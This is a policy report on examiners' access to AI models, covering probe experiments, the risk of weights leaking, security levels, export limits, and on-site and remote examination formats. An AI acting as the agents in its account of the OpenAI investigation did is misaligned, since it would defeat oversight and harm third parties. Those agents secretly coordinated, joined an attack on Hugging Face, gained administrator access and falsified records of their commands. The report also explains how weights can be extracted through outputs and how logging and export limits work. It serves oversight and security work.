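Most of these experiments compare a few kinds of access and keep the examiner's other resources fixed. Goyal and colleagues varied together the access to internals ℓ, the number of queries n and the probe size p, which they call "compute". For each combination, they trained probes 64 times with different random choices and plotted the best result. They drew curves through combinations that gave equally good results. If a curve connects shallow access and many queries with deep access and few queries, an examiner can make up for shallower access with more queries.

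In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. For a classifier f and a group label a, the fairness gap is

Δ = |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|,

the difference between its average predictions for the two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and measured the average error of the probe's estimates.

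The second task was to detect when a developer, asked about one input, dishonestly returns the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers, choosing substitute inputs that changed the prediction but produced a response that still looked plausible. An examiner might use the same idea to catch a developer that substitutes a different model.

For the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four open language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). The training examples came from conversations in which the model had a hidden instruction to answer truthfully or to deceive.

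| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of queries (n) | 4–100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | 100–3,000 conversations for each language model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Effect of deeper access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | AUROC rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer |
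| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with probes of at least 10,000 parameters | Helps up to about 100 queries | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |
| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little beyond the smallest sizes | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |

Access to the weights made little difference to measuring fairness because the fairness gap is a property of the outputs. The main difficulty is estimating two averages accurately, and more queries help with that.

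For manipulation, queries could not replace access. When the probe was given only the prediction, it did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it retains information about the input that later layers discard.

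For detecting lies, most of the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output. With that layer and 100 conversations, the probe's average AUROC was 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. With that layer and 3,000 conversations, it was 0.98. Mistral was an exception, because detection kept improving with deeper access and more queries could make up for the missing layers.

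### Whether this holds for frontier models

The general pattern for fairness and manipulation probably carries over to leading language models, because it follows from what each task requires, but the amounts probably do not. The classifiers take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 parameters each, while leading language models have many billions. The amount of compute involved is also much smaller here than in a real examination. Training a probe with 200,000 parameters takes little compute, and an examiner would need compute mainly to run the model under examination.

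The lie-detection task used much larger models, but its probes did poorly on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new kinds. On one kind, in which a model under pressure changes its usual answer, the probes scored slightly below 0.5 on two of the models. Training on more conversations often worsened the results on new lies, and deeper access did the same for some kinds. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive more than deception itself. An examiner of a commercial model would face this problem too, because nobody can supply a labelled set of the lies it tells in ordinary use.

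The results also varied between models in ways that size does not explain. The AUROC from the reply text alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness* likewise found no steady trend with size, and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters distinguished tests from ordinary use better in its answers than one with 27 billion. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the level of access that was enough for one model will be enough for the next.

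Goyal and colleagues' scale of access stops at activations and leaves out gradients, fine-tuning and training data. The diminishing returns they found therefore do not apply to the methods that did best in the sandbagging game and in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. Direct evidence from frontier models may come from work now under way. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside assessors would work in a secure environment on its premises. One of them is Goodfire, which made the sparse autoencoders used in AuditBench.

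### When more queries can replace deeper access

A regulator could reasonably ask for more queries instead of access to internals. Queries put the weights at less risk, and AI agents can run them in bulk, which suits a regulator with few staff. The best tools in AuditBench relied on queries. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones. They also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an open model and trying the results on the closed models, which an examiner can do without access to the closed models' internals.

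A model's outputs can also be used to train a "student" model to imitate it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tests auditing on such students. An auditor who had not been told the planted behaviours needed fewer answers to identify them from the students than from the original models. But the researchers had used their knowledge of each behaviour to pick the most revealing version of the student. The auditor also often raised false alarms. With one prompt, it correctly concluded that an unmodified Llama model had no hidden behaviour only 8% of the time.

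Queries work best when the examiner already knows roughly what to look for. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of beneficiary and triggering condition, but conclude that it would be too expensive even for a fairly modest list. With 500 possible beneficiaries, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per combination, an examiner would need a million conversations to check for a single type of loyalty.

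Goyal and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors could negotiate all the terms of access together, so that a developer unwilling to share a model's internals might offer more queries or computing power instead. In the EU, access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and a developer could cite the fairness result to argue that a discrimination check does not need activations. The Commission would have the better argument for access to them if it suspected that the developer was altering responses or the model was concealing an ability.

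## How weights and training data can leak during an examination

Giving an examiner deeper access increases how much can be stolen. The thief might be the examiner, an employee of the developer, or an intruder who gets in through a connection the developer opened for the examination. All three arrangements face broadly the same threats, but some are more exposed to particular ones.

### The main threats

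The most damaging leak is a direct copy of the weights. Anyone who can read the file could copy it to a portable drive or send it over a network. An examiner who can only run computations on the weights has no file to copy. Well-resourced attackers may also try to extract secrets from the hardware, including secure enclaves.

The best-known leak of a leading model happened after Meta gave copies of LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, because Meta did not intend to publish the weights but had not protected them adequately. A regulator would take on the same risk if it insisted on its own unprotected copy, which none of the three arrangements provides.

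Reconstructing a model from its outputs is slower than copying its weights. Every output carries some information about the model, and log-probabilities, activations and gradients carry much more than text. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and that activations and gradients might allow an examiner to recover some of the weights. Someone with enough ordinary replies can also train another model to imitate the original. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

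Nobody knows how much of a leading model an attacker could recover this way. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with more than thirty experts. Most agreed that the feasibility of such attacks was highly uncertain.

Stolen credentials let an outsider do whatever the examiner is allowed to do. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes attackers who trick evaluators into revealing their passwords, and an evaluator who carelessly stores credentials where others can find them. Elsewhere in the software industry, Google reported in August 2025 that attackers had stolen access tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and had used the tokens to take large volumes of data. Remote access is the most exposed arrangement, because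 a stolen login may work from anywhere. At the developer's premises, a thief would usually have to get into the building as well.

Examiners' accounts can also stay open by mistake after the examination ends. This gives an attacker more time to use them, and the developer is less likely to be monitoring them by then.

Confidential material can leak through mistakes as well as attacks. Tlaie and Farrell give the example of a shared test environment that shows one project's data to another team because of a configuration error. Hurel and colleagues mention an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning. An outside body that examines several developers' models has more opportunities to make such mistakes.

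Examiners may also learn how the developer trains its models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these methods are valuable because improvements in them halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An examiner might pick up a method from a conversation or a glance at a screen and remember it, which controls on file transfers cannot prevent. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could pass on such knowledge without meaning to. On-site examiners probably learn the most, because they meet the staff.

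Personal data can leak whether an examiner reads the training data or only tests the model. Some privacy tests try to make a model repeat personal information from its training data. If a test succeeds, the examiner's results contain that information and need the same protection as the original data.

### The RUSI taskforce's matrix

Hurel and colleagues set out to rate these threats for each kind of access. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including engineers, evaluators and security specialists from developers, governments and civil society. The result, published in May 2026, is the Access–Risk Matrix. It lists eight kinds of access, and the four most relevant to a regulator have these ratings:

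| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Modifying internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Rebuilding it from knowledge of how it was made | Low | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Bypassing its safeguards | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
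| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access left open | Medium | Not rated | High | Not rated |

A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" means that the access helps noticeably, and "low" means that it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings are not probabilities. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and expect to revise them as evidence accumulates.

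Two of the ratings would mislead a regulator that took them at face value. "Reading internals" covers reading both activations and the weights file, and its theft rating is high because of the weights file. An examiner who receives only activations poses a smaller risk of theft, though they could still try to reconstruct the weights. "Modifying internals" has the worst ratings overall, largely because someone could plant hidden behaviour or remove safeguards. That is a serious danger if the examiner can change the model that customers use. If the examiner instead fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers, and the developer deletes it afterwards, any tampering is confined to that copy.

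Some gaps in the matrix are also odd. It gives no rating for access left open to someone who can read the model's internals, yet an account that can still be used to open the weights file a month after the examination is plainly dangerous. Hurel and colleagues themselves conclude that leaving access open worsens threats for every type of access.

They then propose controls for each risk, and make the developer responsible for all the technical ones:

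- Against theft, they recommend secure enclaves, environments that allow no exports, and logging and review of the examiner's sessions.
- Against reconstruction, they recommend interfaces limited to the agreed task, review of query patterns, and a ban on collecting replies to train another model.
- Against stolen credentials, they recommend hardware security keys, the minimum necessary permissions, and a check of the evaluator's own security before access begins.
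- Against access left open, they recommend credentials that expire automatically and a checklist for closing accounts.

The list has no entry for tampering, despite the high rating. The nearest control is fine-tuning in an isolated environment, which appears under bypassing safeguards.

Session logs and reviews of query patterns can also expose the examiner's test questions. Recording only how much data each session sends out would avoid this exposure and still reveal a large transfer. However, it would be less useful for detecting reconstruction attempts, which depend on the content of the queries.

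Google, whose own models such controls would protect, funded the project. The paper does not obviously favour developers, and it argues against blanket restrictions on access. Its scope is a more important limit for a regulator, because Hurel and colleagues considered only evaluation companies and independent researchers, and excluded government regulators and law enforcement. Many of their controls depend on a contract in which the evaluator accepts terms in return for access. A regulator that can order access has less reason to accept a developer's terms, so the law or the access decision would have to impose equivalent duties on the regulator's staff.

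### RAND's security levels

The matrix shows which risks an examination raises, but not how strong the developer's defences need to be. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should usually stop. The levels are cumulative, so a site at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers | Requirements that affect a site hosting examiners |
|---|---|---|
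| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights, limit access to relevant staff and log it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Keep weights on servers only, restrict and log visitors, and put guests on a separate network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let nobody read the weights directly, except on an isolated network, and approve sensitive actions in advance |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed hackers in their standard operations | Keep third parties away from the weights, ban phones and laptops nearby, and limit outgoing data in hardware |
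| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Isolate the network completely, let nobody work alone, and have several people approve any data that leaves |

SL3 is the first level designed to guard against insiders, so it is the natural minimum for a site that gives examiners access to a model's internals. At this level, people can use functions that the security team has checked, run their own code in an environment that limits its output, or work freely on an isolated network in a room without personal devices. RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the output-limited environment and 50 to use the isolated network. If the same limits covered visitors, a team of ten examiners would take up a fifth of the places on the isolated network.

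SL4 is harder to reconcile with an examination. RAND asks for a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected area around them, and it makes no exception for regulators. Read literally, this would exclude the European Commission's inspectors as well as private evaluators. They could still send requests through a simple interface that runs the model and, if necessary, fine-tunes it, but RAND does not provide for it to return activations.

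A developer aiming for SL4 could therefore argue that the Commission's request is incompatible with good security. This argument has limits because RAND wrote its levels as guidance for companies and says they are not a complete standard. Its experts also disagreed about the levels, with some thinking SL3 was enough against every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

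RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its 2026 update, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, keeps the levels for weights but renames them WSL1 to WSL5, and adds a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for training methods. A developer can choose a different level on each scale, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

The new scale's main principle is to divide information so that few people know all of it. For a site that hosts examiners, this suggests giving them a room away from the research staff and only the documents they need. At the highest levels, the measures include shielded facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel, some of which may need government help. Protecting methods this strictly would make it hard for examiners to interview staff, and interviews are often how they learn what the documents leave out.

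### How far an export limit helps

Because weights are large, a developer can slow down theft by limiting how much data leaves the examination environment. A model with 744 billion parameters (individual weights), each stored in 8 bits (one byte), takes up 744 gigabytes (GB). If the environment lets out at most 1 GB a day, copying the whole model takes 744 days, or just over two years. By then the model may be out of date, and the developer has had more time to detect the theft.

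That estimate is too generous to the defender. RAND points out that a model still works fairly well when each weight is cut to 4 bits, so a thief needs only half the data. It adds that in some designs, part of the model, such as a quarter, might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size.

| What the thief needs | Data | Time at 1 GB a day |
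|---|---|---|
| Full copy at 8 bits | 744 GB | 744 days |
| Full copy at 4 bits | 372 GB | 372 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 93 GB | 93 days |
| One-tenth of the original file | 74 GB | 74 days |

RAND's limits are much tighter than 1 GB a day. For SL3, it suggests letting out less than 1% of the weights' size each year, which for this model is 7.4 GB, or about 20 megabytes (MB) a day. For SL4, it suggests about 5% a year, or 102 MB a day. The SL4 limit is higher, but it covers every connection to the protected area, while the SL3 limit covers only the environment where people run their own code.

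At SL5, RAND caps the data leaving the isolated network at 50 GB a month. That is enough to remove this entire model in 15 months, so protection depends more on the people who must review and approve each transfer than on the cap.

The limit also has to apply to all researchers combined. RAND suggests that each researcher could have a quota of 1 GB a month. At that rate, one person would need 62 years to extract the example model, but fifty people pooling their quotas would need only 15 months.

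An export limit strict enough to protect the weights allows an examiner to take out few raw activations. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with 8,192 activations each, so a single token produces 655,360 numbers, or 1.3 MB at two bytes each. With a daily limit of 1 GB, an examiner could export the activations for about 760 tokens, or seven replies of 100 tokens. With a limit of 20 MB, the examiner could export the activations for 15 tokens.

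Exporting the activations for 3,000 such replies at 1 GB a day would take more than a year, while exporting the model's weights would take less than five months. If the developer raised the limit enough to make exporting the activations practical, stealing the weights would become practical too.

Summaries computed inside the environment are far smaller:

| What leaves the environment | Size for 3,000 replies |
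|---|---|
| All activations from all 80 layers | 393 GB |
| One layer's activations, averaged over each reply | 49 MB |
| A probe for one layer, with one score per reply | About 28 kilobytes |

The scores are also small enough for a person to check before the scores leave the environment. Nobody could search 393 GB of activations by eye for a hidden piece of the weights. The examiner loses some flexibility, because a new question may require another run inside the environment. The developer therefore needs to keep the environment available until the analysis is finished.

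Even small outputs can leak weights. RAND warns that someone could extract the whole file by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight, and that letting users choose the loss function creates a similar problem. White-box access includes custom loss functions, so the developer has to check what the examiner's code does and count the total output over the whole examination.

Some experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate users. Summaries would make the limits less of a hindrance for planned tests, but not for exploratory work, where examiners may not know what to measure until they have looked at the activations.

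### Whether examiners add much to the insider risk

Developers already trust many of their own employees with sensitive access. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though the practice is likely to decline. A developer that allows this does not meet even RAND's SL2. Examiners who work for a few weeks through a monitored interface seem to add little risk by comparison.

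Charnock and colleagues similarly consider leaks by third parties unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risk with technical, legal and physical safeguards that other industries already use. They observe that developers often invite outside evaluators when no law requires it, which suggests that developers expect the benefits to outweigh the risks.

But examiners could pose a greater risk than employees. They answer to another organisation, whose computers and staff give attackers a new way in. A regulator that examines several leading models would be an especially attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. RAND's experts estimated that a capable criminal group had a 60–80% chance of using bribery to get closer to the weights of a company with only basic security. An attacker could also try to bribe an examiner, and the developer would be less likely to notice a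 change in the behaviour of someone it barely knows.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

How much an examination adds to the risk of a leak depends partly on how many people already have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a leak in a year. Nobody has measured the real figure. With n people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If 500 employees have access, adding ten examiners for a year raises the chance from 39.4% to 40.0%. If only 30 employees have access, adding ten examiners raises it from 2.96% to 3.92%, an increase of about a third.

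If the ten examiners stay for one month and their access ends on time, the second figure rises only to 3.04%. Examiners may well be more likely than employees to be targeted. But even if each examiner were five times as likely as an employee to cause a leak, a one-month visit by all ten would add less risk than leaving ten ordinary employee accounts open for the year.

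## On-premises review

An on-premises review keeps the weights behind the developer's existing defences and does not require a new connection that an intruder could use. The developer's staff can also supervise the work and inspect whatever leaves the building. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this format for its security but call it "currently unfeasible". Governments may see foreign inspectors as spies or as a threat to their sovereignty, and AI has no neutral inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. These obstacles apply to compulsory inspections across borders, but developers can still invite examiners in, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Tlaie and Farrell recommend such invitations in the meantime.

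### How a review works

The two sides start by agreeing on the scope: which versions of the model the examiners may use, what they may run on it, which questions they are trying to answer and how long they have. In a voluntary review, the developer has the final word because it can call off the visit. When the European Commission orders access, its decision sets the terms. A badly drawn scope can leave out what matters most or give examiners no right to follow up on unexpected findings. Tlaie and Farrell suggest borrowing standard terms of engagement from auditing, which list each side's responsibilities and the activities that are out of scope. A regulator would also want a clause that lets it extend the visit.

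The examiners' organisation then chooses its team, and the developer checks the names for security risks and ties to competitors. A developer with an unlimited right to object could reject the most capable examiners, so a regulator should require it to give reasons for any objection. Government security clearance can take months, so a regulator has to clear its examiners before it needs them. Tlaie and Farrell recommend training examiners to handle confidential material, including rehearsals of a breach. They warn that legal safeguards for confidentiality must not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

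On arrival, the examiners hand over their phones and laptops and enter a closed room with computers connected only to an isolated network that holds the model. The developer controls entry, working hours and equipment, and its main worry is that someone will bring in a hidden camera or drive. The examiners are most concerned about being cut off from the internet, their usual software and the colleagues they would normally ask, because anything they forgot to bring delays them.

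Examiners bring their own code, which the developer scans for malicious software before loading it. The developer's engineers will probably also have to adapt the code to its internal systems. The examiners can then record activations, compute gradients or fine-tune a separate copy of the model, but everything they see passes through software that the developer controls. A fault or a deliberate change in that software could give them incomplete results. The developer could also load a different model from the one its customers use, which calls for separate checks. To test the software itself, examiners can run a small open model on it and compare the activations with those recorded elsewhere. A match shows that the software works, at least for that model.

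The developer logs what the examiners do and may keep a staff member in the room. Because the record of commands could reveal the test questions, it could go into a sealed file that the two sides open only in a dispute, while the developer keeps only the records of door access, devices and data volumes. The developer's administrators could still read the questions from the machines they run, so it is safer to treat every question used on site as exposed and to keep others back for later models.

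The developer checks all notes and results before they leave the room. Handwritten notes are harder to check than probe scores, because one line about a training method may help a competitor more than a gigabyte of results. The developer may also withhold unfavourable evidence by calling it a trade secret. If a full copy of the notes and results stays at the site under seal, a regulator or court can decide later whether the developer was right to withhold something.

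The last step is to decide what the public may read. A private evaluator can publish only what its contract allows, but a regulator can insist on receiving the complete findings, so the developer's objections affect only the published version.

Because the developer's staff load the code and check the results, they control how fast the review goes. If each check takes one working day, every round of sending code in and getting results out takes two days, and ten rounds use up the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. A regulator can prevent this by setting a time limit for each check before the visit begins.

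### The investigation at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face led to an unusually well-documented visit. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the breach, although OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its own findings.

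The agreement of 29 July limited the investigators to seven questions. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

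OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. That left out May, when agents in training first used a message board, and 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. A regulator concerned about loss of control would probably have wanted to examine both events.

The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling a model that has just broken out is sensible, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do so again. The investigators worked from records instead, so their visit is also a poor guide to examining weights on site.

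Those records also came from OpenAI. The investigators could not search its systems and had to ask for what they wanted. The two sides had originally planned only one visit. The investigators began the first visit with about 80 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI later added about 200 more and supplied the full set of messages late on the final day.

On a second visit in early August, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of agent activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already received. This time they could trace 99 of 100 random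 messages to an agent in the set.

On the last visit, the investigators learned from the extra data that agents had falsified records of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. A report based on the planned two days would have missed this. Any examiner who depends on a developer for records could use the same sampling test, provided the developer supplies material to sample from.

OpenAI also supplied the tools. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents read them, using about $400,000 of free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR reports that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI at first limited the investigators to 40 million tokens a minute, and had raised the limit to 400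 million by the last visit.

A regulator might prefer to bring another company's model, but a closed model could run on OpenAI's machines only if its developer handed over the weights. Sending the transcripts to that developer instead would expose OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. An open model avoids both problems, though it may be less capable.

The investigators also had difficulties after they left the building. They had written part of their report on site, and OpenAI sent it to them the next morning. Some evidence stayed behind, so in one case they could no longer confirm whether an agent had carried out an experiment that would ruin its chances on the test.

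OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the visit. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the top of the public version, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers cannot see the redactions, so they have to rely on that statement. METR acknowledges that the investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

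OpenAI and METR both published their accounts on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the investigation independent, and OpenAI's technical report adds that the investigation informed the company's own analysis. The two accounts differ in emphasis, and without the visit the public would have had only OpenAI's. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, while METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. OpenAI quotes several agents that refused to take part. METR found that more than 90% of the agents active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined the attack, and that ethical doubts very rarely held them back.

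The day before the agreement, METR had published its own view of how outsiders should investigate such incidents. The Decoder lists the access it asked for, most of which OpenAI provided only in part or not at all:

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
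| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | By the last visit, a little over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |

### Source-code rooms

OpenAI wrote many of the rules for its own examination, but a judge can impose such rules in American patent cases. A company that sues a competitor for copying its invention often needs to read the competitor's source code, and neither side trusts the other. The federal court for Northern California, which hears many technology cases, publishes a model order for this situation.

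The owner of the code puts it on a secured computer in a locked room, usually at its lawyers' offices, with no connection to the internet or other machines. The other side's lawyers and approved experts may read it there but may not copy it to any device. They can ask for paper copies of limited portions they need for court documents, and orders in individual cases often cap the number of pages. The owner may watch them, but only to prevent unauthorised copying. The owner can object to an expert in advance, and the judge decides if the two sides cannot agree.

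These rooms show that opponents can examine each other's most valuable secrets without trusting each other, as long as someone with authority over both enforces the rules. The limit on watching the reviewer would suit an AI examination particularly well, because the developer could have someone in the room without being entitled to study the examiner's questions.

Printing limits would protect weights even better than they protect code. At about 3,000 characters a page, 500 pages hold 1.5 megabytes, or 0.0002% of a 744-gigabyte model. But a training method might fit on one page, so someone would still have to read what the examiners print. Lawyers can learn a lot by reading code, but a reading room is too limited for most work on a model, because weights are billions of numbers that mean little until a computer runs them.

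A copyright case shows what can go wrong when the owner runs the machines. In 2024 *The New York Times* and other publishers were searching OpenAI's training data for their articles, on computers that OpenAI had set up for them. In November their lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased the search results on one of these computers. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure, so the publishers had to redo part of the work. Their lawyers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested. Regular sealed backups would have protected both sides against this kind of loss.

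### The Huawei centre

A source-code room closes when the case ends, but the United Kingdom has also used a permanent site. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone and broadband networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearance. After a parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement in 2013, the government set up an oversight board under a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Each year, Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

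The board's first three annual reports were favourable. In 2018 it said it could give only limited assurance that Britain was managing the risks to national security, and in 2019 it found that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised the year before. In one product for mobile networks, the centre had found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, some of them years out of date. British officials blamed such defects on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

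Examiners paid by a company can therefore produce findings that damage it, at least when the government vets the examiners and an official board publishes the results. The centre needed the years it had to learn how Huawei built its products, because many of the worst problems lay in the company's engineering process rather than in any single flaw. A visit of a few days would probably have found some of the flaws but missed the problems in the process.

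Even with on-site access, the centre also could not be sure that it had examined the right code. When its staff compiled the source code that Huawei had given them, they could not reliably reproduce the software running in British networks. An AI examiner faces the same doubt about whether the model provided for review is the one the public uses.

The board could report that Huawei had not fixed the faults found, but it could not force the company to fix them. In July 2020 the government ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, but the reason it gave was new American sanctions that would disrupt Huawei's chip supply. A regulator that sends examiners to a developer needs separate powers to act on what they find.

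### Resident bank examiners

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve keep teams at the largest banks all year. Each team is assigned to one bank, where it attends meetings, reads internal reports and questions managers. Anthropic compared its own arrangement to this practice in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff nearly the same access as an employee.

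The usual criticism of resident examiners is that they come to adopt the bank's point of view. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the danger. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and hesitated to raise concerns with their own superiors. One person told Beim that the change in attitude was visible within three weeks of an examiner starting the job.

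In 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made while assigned to Goldman Sachs. Segarra claimed that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Both accounts concern one institution and rely heavily on what insiders said.

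Examiners who work on site can still miss important information. JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades by a unit in London, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the unit's results out of some of its regular reports and that the OCC had failed to notice. METR's investigators found the same kind of gap in their first transcripts because they tested for it.

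Evidence from banking also suggests that distance makes supervision worse. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after regulators closed local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. The examiners had worked near the banks, not inside them, so the study supports keeping examiners close but does not show that they need to work on site.

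Bank regulators try to limit the risk of capture by moving examiners to another bank every few years. But turnover can weaken supervision. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that it had contributed to the New York Fed's failure to examine JPMorgan's London trading more closely. Another remedy is to separate the people who gather evidence from those who judge it. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve gave a committee run from Washington more control over supervision of the largest banks. An AI regulator could similarly have resident examiners collect the evidence and colleagues based elsewhere decide what it means.

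## Remote access through an interface or a controlled workspace

An examiner can do much of the same work from their own office, using machines that the developer owns and runs. The idea predates the current law. In 2022, Toby Shevlane suggested in GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that developers give researchers special logins with deeper access than paying customers have.

A remote login can give the examiner access to a research API, which offers a fixed set of operations on the model. It can also give access to a controlled workspace, where the examiner writes and runs their own code on the developer's network but can take nothing out without approval.

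### How a research API works

A request to a research API goes through five steps:

1. The examiner names the model version, the inputs and the operation, such as "return the activations at layer 40".
2. A gateway checks the examiner's identity, whether the operation is on the permitted list and how much of the examiner's quota is left.
3. The developer's server runs the model and carries out the operation.
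4. A filter cuts the result down to what the agreement allows, for example by rounding the numbers.
5. The server sends the result to the examiner and usually logs the request.

Fine-tuning works similarly. The examiner uploads training examples, the server trains a separate copy of the model, and the examiner gets back only a name to use when querying that copy.

Ideally, a regulator would have "de facto white-box" access, which allows everything except copying the weights. A fixed menu of operations falls short because it contains only those the developer thought of. Casper and colleagues consider it an open research problem to make an API comprehensive, flexible and secure at the same time.

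Outputs can reveal weights in ways that are easy to overlook. Some methods for tracing a reply to its causes multiply each weight by the activation that feeds into it. An examiner who receives both the product and the activation can recover the weight by division. If the product is 0.06 and the activation is 2, the weight is 0.03.

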